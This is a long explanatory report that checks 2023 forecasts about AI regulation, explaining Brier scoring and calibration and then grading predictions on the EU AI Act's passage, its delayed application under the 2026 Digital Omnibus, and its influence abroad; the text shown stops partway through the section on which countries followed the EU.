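# How accurate were the 2023 predictions about AI regulation and geopolitics?

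## What was predicted in 2023, and how a prediction is scored

During 2023 and the first months of 2024, forecasting websites, think tanks, consultancies and annual reports published many predictions about how governments would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and compete over it. Most addressed fairly concrete questions, such as whether the European Union would pass its AI law and whether an American presidential order on AI would survive. Others were whether countries would sign anything binding, and whether the United States would cut China off from more chips and thereby hold back Chinese AI. By December 2026 events had answered many of these questions, so it is possible to check who was right and how confident they were.

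### Why 2023

The rush to regulate AI began with ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022 and that gained over a million users within five days. Six months later, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a statement on the risk of human extinction, and governments hurried to respond (TIME, 2023). The European Union had announced the AI Act, a general law on AI, in April 2021, and the act entered final negotiations in June 2023. Talks stalled in November when France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on foundation models (models usable for many tasks), but negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. President Biden had signed a 63-page executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days after he signed it, officials from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

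The United States also tightened its chip export controls that autumn, according to GZERO Media's *2023* (2023). These controls require a licence to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI in the spring and had binding rules in force by August. *AI lang syne* (2024), a review by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the binding rules along with Chinese rules on synthetic media that also took effect that year.

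Almost all of this was unfinished at the end of 2023. The AI Act still needed a final text and formal votes, the executive order had mostly told agencies to write guidance, and an American presidential election was ten months away. A GovTech column (2024) called 2023 a "blockbuster year" for AI regulation and then discussed the next twelve months. DGA Group's *AI Decrypted* (2024) expected governments to find it difficult to keep up the momentum.

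### Who made the predictions

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment Open are websites where many people give probabilities on questions with deadlines. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules someone applies at the end to decide whether it counts as Yes or No. Forecasters enter a probability and revise it as news comes in, and the site combines their numbers into a crowd forecast. Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, publishes a time-weighted median of all forecasts. In 2023 it also computed a second figure that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

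Think tanks seldom give numbers. The *2024 AI Policy Forecast* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, for example, presents ten policy questions to monitor. Risk consultancies, which advise companies and investors, are bolder in tone. Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI* (2024), an entry in its yearly list of top risks, predicted that regulatory efforts would falter in 2024 and that technology companies would remain largely unconstrained. The best-known annual list of AI predictions is in the State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field that ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition.

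### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for a forecast with a number attached is the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the probability as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is (p − y)², averaged over all questions, and lower is better. (Some tournaments double it.) Take an invented forecaster with three questions:

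| Invented question | Probability of Yes | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the law by June | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The ministry bans a second product this year | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Two governments sign a treaty by December | 95% | No | 0.9025 |

The forecaster's average score is 0.344. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse despite leaning the right way on two of the three questions. The treaty forecast alone pushed the average above 0.25. If it had been 60% instead of 95%, it would have scored 0.36, and the average would have been 0.163.

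This severity has a purpose. Suppose an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts q. With probability p the event happens and costs (1 − q)²; otherwise it fails to happen and costs q². Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that the expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is due to chance and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Simpler rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster predicting whether a die will land on six would score higher on average by answering 5% than by answering the true 17%.

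Because of the first term, a raw Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Even a perfect forecaster of coin tosses gets 0.25, while someone who says 5% for a long run of events that happen 5% of the time gets 0.0475 with no insight into any of them. That 5% is a base rate, the frequency of events of a given kind, which is where most good forecasts start. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 rare-event questions. A forecaster who calls every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but has a modest edge on the coin tosses averages about 0.1 and looks clearly better.

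Rare events are usually the interesting ones in politics, but a forecaster can easily be right in most years by predicting that little will change. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than people who say 2%.

Calibration is a separate test, which compares stated probabilities with how often events happen. Of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. A forecaster who quotes the base rate every time can be well calibrated but useless. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who separates Yes from No events well can also earn a good Brier score while being overconfident. That overconfidence matters to a company deciding whether to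 prepare for a law, because the company has to weigh the law's probability against costs.

### How many questions it takes

Measuring calibration takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of five independent events, there is a 17% chance that all five happen, which would make the forecaster look too timid, and a 16% chance that two or fewer happen, which would look like incompetence. Even with a hundred such forecasts, the true frequency can only be estimated to within about nine percentage points.

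Metaculus had this problem with its own AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a user's analysis of data from March 2023, found that the crowd's Brier score in the artificial intelligence category was 0.237, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this category held only a small part of its AI questions and that the crowd scored 0.207 on all 64 with a Yes or No answer. Its staff then simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on those 64 questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The data could not show whether the real crowd was well or badly calibrated.

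Identifying the best forecaster is harder still. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical error ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won. The top forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores, while at least one of the many slightly worse forecasters always got lucky. The model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but real forecasters read the same newspapers, so their errors are not. The effect also faded when Aldous removed the near-perfect contestants. Even so, one impressive correct prediction about AI policy in 2023 is weak evidence of skill.

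### Late forecasts, narrow criteria and vague words

People most often quote a platform's final crowd forecast, the combined probability when the question closes. By then a vote may be scheduled or a draft rule may have leaked, which makes the outcome easier to predict. On the Metaculus data from March 2023, the crowd's average Brier score over the whole life of its questions was 0.126. The platform's track-record page, which by default evaluated forecasts at the moment of resolution, gave the same crowd a better score of 0.092. Metaculus does not give individual forecasters this advantage. It averages their scores over time, so a forecast that stood for a day counts twenty-four times as much as one that stood for an hour. Crowd forecasts should be scored the same way, and a forecast from months before the event is a much better test of foresight than the final one.

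Resolution criteria cause a different problem. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose rules don't make clear how to resolve them, from misaligned ones, whose rules are clear but don't match what the asker wanted to know. His example of misalignment is a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. The contract therefore paid out as No, and anyone who had correctly forecast the launch lost.

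Looser wording doesn't solve the problem, because it only postpones the argument until the question is resolved. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, calls this difficulty the rigor-relevance trade-off. Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions about the same development, so that no single clause decides everything, though he admits that this costs more and can bore the forecasters. A reader looking back needs to check the criteria before crediting or blaming a crowd, because "Will the law pass?" may turn out to mean publication in an official journal by a given day.

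Some forecasts from consultancies and think tanks can't be scored because no outcome could contradict them. Eurasia Group wrote in January 2024 that AI "may or may not have a disruptive impact" that year, but that sooner or later it would. Forecasts of a "risk of" some event have the same flaw. Phrases like "a fair chance" are hardly better, because people interpret them so differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants to turn the same phrase into a number, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*.

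Numerical forecasts about world politics lose accuracy when they are rounded to the coarse steps that phrases like "likely" and "very unlikely" stand for. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, on both short and long horizons. This is evidence against the argument many analysts use to defend vague language, that world politics does not allow precision.

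### Grading predictions without numbers

The accuracy of vague forecasts can be measured to some extent. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues extracted 237 predicted events from 14 documents on political affairs, including two declassified US intelligence estimates. Experienced readers estimated the probability that the text implied for each event. Other raters, who never saw the documents, researched whether the events had occurred. When two of them reached a verdict on the same event, they agreed 79% of the time. The implied probabilities were fairly well calibrated, off by about 11 percentage points on average.

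That procedure needs a panel, so this report uses a simpler rule for any prediction without a probability, with three grades borrowed from the State of AI Report. A prediction is a hit if the event happened, in substance and on time. It is a partial if the direction was right but the event came late, at the wrong size or through a different actor than the prediction stated. Anything else is a miss. The State of AI Report is stricter about time, and counts a prediction that comes true only after its deadline as a miss. If the forecaster set no deadline, this report grades the prediction on the state of affairs in December 2026. A sentence that no outcome could contradict gets no grade.

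Each verdict has to come with its reason, because a grader can be generous in awarding a "partial." The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat its partials with suspicion. Hindsight could also bias the grades, since anyone grading in 2026 knows how things turned out. Lehner and colleagues compared documents that readers had interpreted before and after the events and found no sign that hindsight had inflated the accuracy, although the comparison was small.

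A tally of hits also doesn't show how unlikely the predicted events were. The State of AI Report favors unlikely events, even though this means more of its predictions miss. A consultancy that predicts disagreement among governments can count on a hit, because governments always disagree about something.

### Which predictions survive to be checked

The following cases compare public predictions with what happened. The predictions were made between January 2023 and early 2024, or answer forecasting platform questions that opened earlier and were still open then. Each is specific enough to check and concerns one of seven topics: the passage of the AI Act, its application, American chip controls, their effect on Chinese AI, the executive order, China's own rules, and international agreements.

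These predictions are the easiest to find, not a random sample. They exclude private advice to clients and pages that publishers have taken down. People keep quoting forecasts that came true or failed absurdly, and forget the less striking ones. Lehner and colleagues noticed that, in published forecasts, authors leave out what seems obvious and write far more often about what they expect to happen than about what they don't. Forecasting platforms favour questions that can be settled by a set date. Questions of the form "by 2030" also distort the sample, because they can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline.

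So we cannot use the share of hits across the seven cases to estimate how good AI policy forecasting was in general. Comparing predictions about the same event is more reliable, especially when two sources wrote at about the same time with roughly the same information.

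## Would the EU pass the AI Act, and when?

The European Union passed the AI Act in May 2024, just over two weeks before the European Parliament elections that negotiators had treated as their deadline. This was harder to predict than it looks in hindsight. In November 2023, after the three largest member states objected to a central part of the law, an adviser close to the talks put the chance of finishing before the elections at 50%, and several analysts expected the talks to continue into the new year.

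### From proposal to law

EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. The AI Act took a little over three years to complete these steps.

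| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating mandate, and trilogues begin |
| 10 November 2023 | Parliament's team walks out of a meeting on foundation models |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 2 February 2024 | Ambassadors of the member states endorse the final text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the act |
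| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the act in its Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |

The 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) describe how lawmakers added them in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* A Council draft from later in 2021 largely exempted the models. Drafts from 2022 imposed duties where companies might use a model for high-risk purposes, and Parliament's mandate extended duties to all foundation models, whatever their use. *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says the act was close to ready in late 2022 and that Parliament delayed it significantly by reopening the text after ChatGPT came out.

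### The dispute of November 2023

By late October 2023, negotiators seemed to have agreed on light duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. But at a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for these models, and Parliament's team walked out. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct, and the law to cover applications. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) suggested that they were protecting local companies. The German government championed Aleph Alpha. In France, Cédric O, a former digital minister and an ally of President Macron, led the lobbying for Mistral, a start-up he had co-founded.

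France, Germany and Italy were one government short of a blocking minority in the Council, which requires at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three already met the population threshold. By January 2024 Austria was reportedly leaning their way, according to *Why EU lawmakers won't allow the AI Act to fall*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It dropped the term "foundation model" and required makers of all general-purpose AI models to document how their models work. Models that posed a "systemic risk" would face extra monitoring, and the Commission would at first judge that risk by the computing power used to train them. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a meeting on 27 November still ended without progress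 on the issue.

The last trilogue of the year opened on 6 December, and its first session ran for 22 hours. By its end, negotiators had provisionally settled the rules for foundation models on terms close to the Commission's compromise, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They were then held up by a dispute over police use of facial recognition and similar techniques in public places. Governments wanted to allow this and Parliament wanted to ban it, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). Negotiators announced a deal late on 8 December.

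### Four questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open had questions on several of these steps. Their last forecasts before closing look very good:

| Question | Last forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Parliament adopt its mandate before 16 June 2023? (Metaculus) | 62% | Yes | Brier score 0.144 |
| Will the act regulate foundation models? (Metaculus) | 99% | Yes | Brier score 0.0001 |
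| When will the EU pass the act? (Metaculus) | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 9 days too late |
| Will the EU publish the act before 25 May 2024? (Good Judgment Open) | 16% | No | Brier score 0.026 |

The three probabilities average a Brier score of 0.057, but most of these numbers date from a time when the answer was nearly known.

The exception is the first question, Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023). It opened only eleven days before the vote, yet its 33 forecasters gave endorsement only a 62% chance. The crowd's average score over the life of the question matches that of a constant forecast of about 64%, so the crowd seems to have been about this unsure throughout. Parliament adopted the mandate two days before the question's cutoff, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. With a majority that large, the only serious doubt was whether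 the vote would be delayed past the cutoff.

Coinspeaker's *EU Parliament Passes AI Draft Act to Regulate Growth and Use* (2023) reported that this vote had passed the law, eleven months before the Council approved it. PhilippSchoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021), the Metaculus question on the date, resolved only on the day the Council approved the act. The question on foundation models resolved seven weeks later, on the day the act was published.

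The final median on the date question, 30 May 2024, was nine days out. That would have been remarkable when the question opened in December 2021, but after Parliament's vote in March 2024 the remaining steps were formal, and law firms were already giving similar dates. Sullivan & Cromwell's *EU to Adopt Sweeping Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, expected the act to become law in the second quarter.

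Foundation models should have been the hardest subject to forecast. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023) opened on 10 October, a month before the walkout, and drew forecasts from 92 people. The crowd forecast was 95% when Improve the News' *EU Agrees on Landmark AI Regulation Deal* quoted it, but negotiators had already announced their agreement. Neither 95% nor 99% dates from the weeks between 10 November and 6 December, when the answer was in doubt. The question also covered only whether the act would regulate these models, not how strictly. From 19 November, even the compromise under discussion contained some rules for them, so Yes was a safer answer than it appeared from the headlines.

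### What people wrote during the dispute

Kai Zenner, an adviser to German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, gave the most informative forecasts from those weeks because he took part in the talks and gave numbers. At the start of November, before the walkout, he saw a 50-50 chance that the text would be final before the elections, as IAPP (2023) reported. Negotiators had yet to agree on more than 100 lines, and translators and lawyers needed time with the text before Parliament could vote. If the talks ran past the elections, he expected a delay until early 2025.

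The walkout lowered Zenner's estimate for only a few days. He said that as he left the room he would have given the act "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. By the following Wednesday he was back at 50-50. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told the same conference that he was convinced they would find a way. He was right, but a lead negotiator could hardly have said anything else in public.

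Several people outside the negotiations predicted no deal in December. Meyer thought the chances of a slip into 2024 were "pretty high" because the Commission's compromise fell far short of what Parliament wanted. The law firm Polsinelli, in *Is the EU AI Act Faltering?* (National Law Review, 2023), thought a delay was likely and expected action in February. Both were wrong, as negotiators reached a deal within two weeks.

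Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group made a forecast that is harder to grade. In GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, he called agreement by the target date of 6 December unlikely, but saw strong political will to reach a compromise before the elections. Both parts were literally correct, since the deal came on 8 December. But it came out of the meeting he expected to fail, so the first part was wrong in substance. The second part was right and mattered more, because a deal in January would still have left time to pass the law.

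The law firm Bristows made the most accurate predictions. In *The EU's AI Act* (2023), written days before the final trilogue, it found it "barely conceivable" that negotiators would fail to agree in principle, given the pressure to finish that year. It also predicted a final text by early February and a vote in Parliament by early April at the latest. All three predictions were correct. Bristows also expected the act to apply two years later, but the EU has since postponed some of the rules. The firm was less certain than these predictions suggest, since the same article called abandonment of the act a "feasible worst-case scenario" if the talks failed.

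Many others made no prediction that can be graded. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the act "could be in trouble", and Kohn and van Neerven called the outcome difficult to predict.

None of these writers predicted that the act would pass without any rules for foundation models, although three governments were demanding roughly that. They worried that the dispute would delay or kill the whole law. The rules survived in a weaker form than Parliament had wanted, a result that forecasts of Yes or No, or of failure or success, couldn't capture. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that makers of all general-purpose models have to provide documentation, respect copyright and summarise their training data, but only makers of models with systemic risk have to reduce their models' risks. The act presumes such a risk above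 10²⁵ training operations, a level that probably fewer than a handful of models had reached at the time.

Good predictions became easier to make after 8 December. The German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Technology Policy Pipeline 2024* correctly predicted that the EU would formally adopt the act despite objections from member states. Pinsent Masons deserves slightly more credit for predicting adoption in the spring, because France was reportedly trying to reopen the talks at the time and Germany was pressing for changes. That threat ended on 2 February, when the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text.

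### Did the election deadline make the timing predictable?

The good forecasts were possible because the EU follows a published procedure and the elections set a deadline for it. Bristows got its dates by counting back from the elections. Pinsent Masons reasoned the same way from Parliament's last pre-election session, on 22 to 25 April. A new Parliament might reopen the file, so the old one had a strong incentive to finish.

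But the pessimists used the same calendar. Zenner gave 50% because little time was left before the elections, and Meyer also stressed the lack of time. If negotiators missed the deadline, they would have to start again in the autumn with new members of Parliament and a new Commission. The plausible dates were therefore either in spring 2024 or in 2025 or so. A forecaster who gave a 55% chance of meeting the deadline would have a median date in spring 2024, and lowering that chance to 45% would move the median later by most of a year. Forecasters could use the calendar to work out when the act would pass if the politics went well, but they had to judge the politics for themselves.

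Zenner's 50% looks too low, though a single outcome can't prove it, and Bristows' near-certainty that December would bring a deal looks too high. There were signs that the dispute could sink the deal: there was a near-blocking minority, the meeting on 27 November was fruitless, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* noted "rising uncertainty" in Brussels before the final round. But the Commission had a workable compromise on paper nine days after the walkout, and the negotiators adopted something close to it in their first session. The two sides disagreed about how much to regulate, which left room to settle on something in between. They also had some time to spare, since Kohn and van Neerven put the real deadline at around February.

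People also misjudged the timing of the last step, the act's entry into force. After Parliament's vote in March, Lewis Silkin's *Historic vote on EU's AI Act* (2024) predicted that the act would enter into force in late April or May, and "certainly before the EU elections in June". It entered into force about two months later than predicted.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open made a similar mistake. *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) opened two weeks after the December deal. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, but the scores show that for much of the question's five months it expected the EU to publish the act in time. The site ranks forecasters by how far their average score beats the median participant's, using the doubled Brier score, where lower scores are better. The leader on this question beat the median by 0.98. Nobody can score below 0, so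 the median participant must have averaged at least 0.98, or 0.49 without the doubling. A constant forecast of 70% for Yes would have earned 0.49, about twice the score of a constant 50% forecast.

The outgoing Parliament was under pressure to vote before the election, and it did so in March, earlier than the April date that Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted* (2024) had expected. The later steps were under much less pressure from the election, and the Council took another ten weeks to approve the act and the EU seven more to publish it.

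## How would the AI Act be applied, and would other countries copy it?

Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, most of the AI Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Many now do, but a few days before that date the EU postponed the most demanding ones, the duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. A system is high-risk if people use it for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device, depends on it. The delay weakened the case for a popular prediction that companies and governments around the world would adopt the EU's rules.

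### The timetable and the missing standards

Haber, who runs the company Lakera, predicted in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* (2024) that the EU would enforce the act within 12 to 24 months, but warned that many technical details were still to come. Bristows had also expected a two-year wait.

The act requires risk management, suitable data and human oversight for high-risk systems, but only in general terms. Technical standards supply much of the detail, in steps that engineers can follow, and the law presumes that a company that follows the standards complies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. The first standard,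 on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

By then the EU had changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the high-risk rules new dates and amended several other parts of the act:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
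| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-made |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
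| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | Not in the 2024 act | 2 December 2026 |

The text of the EU's Omnibus in the Official Journal cites a vote in Parliament on 16 June 2026 and a Council decision on 29 June. Notices from the time agree. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, reported a vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on the day it happened. Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started.

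The other rules went ahead. El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026) reported that a new block of duties took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models also began that day, a year after the duties themselves took effect.

For some systems, the delay may be permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Only systems meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline, 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have sixteen more months to bring hiring or credit-scoring software to market under the exemption.

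Haber's prediction was partly right. The bans took effect 13 months after he wrote, and the duties for general-purpose models after 19 months, both within the range he predicted. But enforcement of those duties began only after 31 months, and most of the act's burden will arrive nearly four years after his article.

### Could anyone have foreseen the delay?

The Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. According to its preamble, applying the rules on time risked significantly raising compliance costs.

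Concern about competitiveness also contributed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that pressure from the Trump administration and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the act. The Omnibus also contains changes that late standards can't explain. It exempts machinery from most of the act, leaving the Commission to write similar requirements into the machinery rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to support their learning. But these concessions are modest. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels mainly gained time.

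Both causes were foreseeable by early 2024. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, before Parliament had adopted its negotiating position, so the standards bodies started work on a law whose text was still changing. The EU published the final text in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. France, Germany and Italy had nearly blocked the act in November 2023 over concerns about competitiveness.

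Some writers identified one of these causes without predicting a delay. Haber knew that the details were missing but still expected enforcement on time. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), explained that the act delegates much of its substance to standards bodies. He focused on who would influence the standards, and expected foreign companies and governments to have a say. The State of AI Report predicted a softer start, but only in its 2024 edition.

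The 2024 elections had pushed negotiators to finish the act, but the standards bodies faced no comparable penalty for being late. If the standards weren't ready, lawmakers could postpone the high-risk rules, and they did so shortly before the rules were due to apply. A forecaster who relied on the official timetable would have correctly predicted when the act would be voted through, but not when the high-risk rules would take effect.

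### Costs and departures

People also worried that complying with the act would be expensive. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) collected the main estimates. The Commission expected the act to add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. The Commission called its own figure a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies did not already meet any of the requirements. High-risk systems would make up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

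None of these numbers can be checked yet, because no company has had to comply with the high-risk rules. The Omnibus attributes a "heavier than expected" burden to missing standards and authorities. The earlier estimates covered the cost of meeting the requirements and proving compliance, but they don't seem to have included the cost of preparing for requirements that nobody had yet spelled out.

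Companies may leave the EU if compliance costs too much. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this unlikely for most large firms, because the EU accounted for at least 15% of the world's AI market and few would give that up. Metaculus asked forecasters a version of this question in *Will OpenAI's ChatGPT be generally available in the European Union* (2023), which opened on 26 May 2023 and asked about 30 June 2024. The 143 forecasters' final forecast was 99%, and the answer was Yes.

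As usual, the final forecast means little, but the crowd did well over the question's whole life. Its average Brier score was roughly 0.002, which matches a constant forecast of about 95%. Forecasters can't have been in serious doubt for long, and they had the right answer many months early. However, the question is a poor test of whether the AI Act would drive companies away, because on 30 June 2024 the act had not yet entered into force, and OpenAI would have no duties as a maker of general-purpose models for another thirteen months. The crowd was right that OpenAI wouldn't leave in anticipation of the law, but Metaculus would have needed a later date to test whether companies would stay once the law applied to them.

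### The Brussels effect

The most ambitious predictions were about the AI Act's influence outside the EU. Hendrix (2023) explains in *Digital Empires* that Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's outsized influence on global markets through its regulations. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules outside the EU though no law requires them to, and de jure when other governments pass laws that draw on the EU's.

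The usual example of EU law spreading abroad is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites let American users erase their data and take it elsewhere, two of the rights the GDPR created. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" (quoted by Crum). A prediction worded that way can't be proved wrong, so it gets no grade. Her theory is more useful because it specifies when the effect should occur. The EU must have a large market, strict rules and the capacity to regulate well. Companies and customers must be unable to avoid the rules easily, and making a separate version of the product for Europe must be costly.

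Siegmann and Anderljung expressed this last condition as an inequality. A company that already makes a compliant product for Europe will sell the same product elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D.

Here R₁ is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the added cost of compliance on those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate non-EU version, F is the fixed cost of adapting that version to other countries' rules, and D is the added cost of maintaining two products instead of one. Suppose a firm's compliant hiring software would earn €95 million abroad and add €4 million in compliance costs, leaving €91 million. A separate version would earn €100 million, with €1 million in compliance costs and €2 million in adaptation costs, leaving €97 million before subtracting D. The firm will sell the European version everywhere only if D is more than €6 million.

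D is large when compliance changes an early stage of development, such as how a company trains a model. It is close to zero when compliance only means adding a notice at the top of a chat window. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices and other regulated products, plausible for software that manages workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, which tend to be local. They thought there might also be one for foundation models, if the act came to cover them.

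They predicted a de jure effect, in which some governments would adopt EU-inspired rules, especially those of countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought American states, particularly California, were much more likely to do this than the US federal government. China had often borrowed from EU law but was already writing its own AI rules. They suggested that the act's most important effect abroad might be to make its requirements for high-risk systems the world's gold standard. They published a summary of the argument again in June 2023, in *The Brussels Effect and AI* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2023).

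Engler expected the act to have less influence outside Europe. He thought manufacturers would apply its rules for regulated products worldwide, because separate production lines are expensive. Global platforms such as LinkedIn would also comply worldwide, since they can't easily isolate their European users. But a developer who builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the act in Europe and ignore much of it elsewhere. Csernatoni, in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in March 2024 that Europe's efforts alone would not create a comprehensive international standard.

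### Which countries followed

South Korea is the best example of a de jure effect. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and hiring, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. The act took effect in January 2026, before the EU's own high-risk rules. Its fines are far smaller than the EU's.

Among major economies, Canada and Brazil had moved closest to the EU's model, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. Canadian lawmakers had worked on an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act since 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill, which then needed the lower house's approval.

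The United Kingdom went its own way. In 2023 its government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of a general AI law. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the UK and the United States both declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that all EU members and China supported, as Crum notes. By then American politicians were treating Brussels "less as a global standard-setter than as a hostile regulator", in the words of The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

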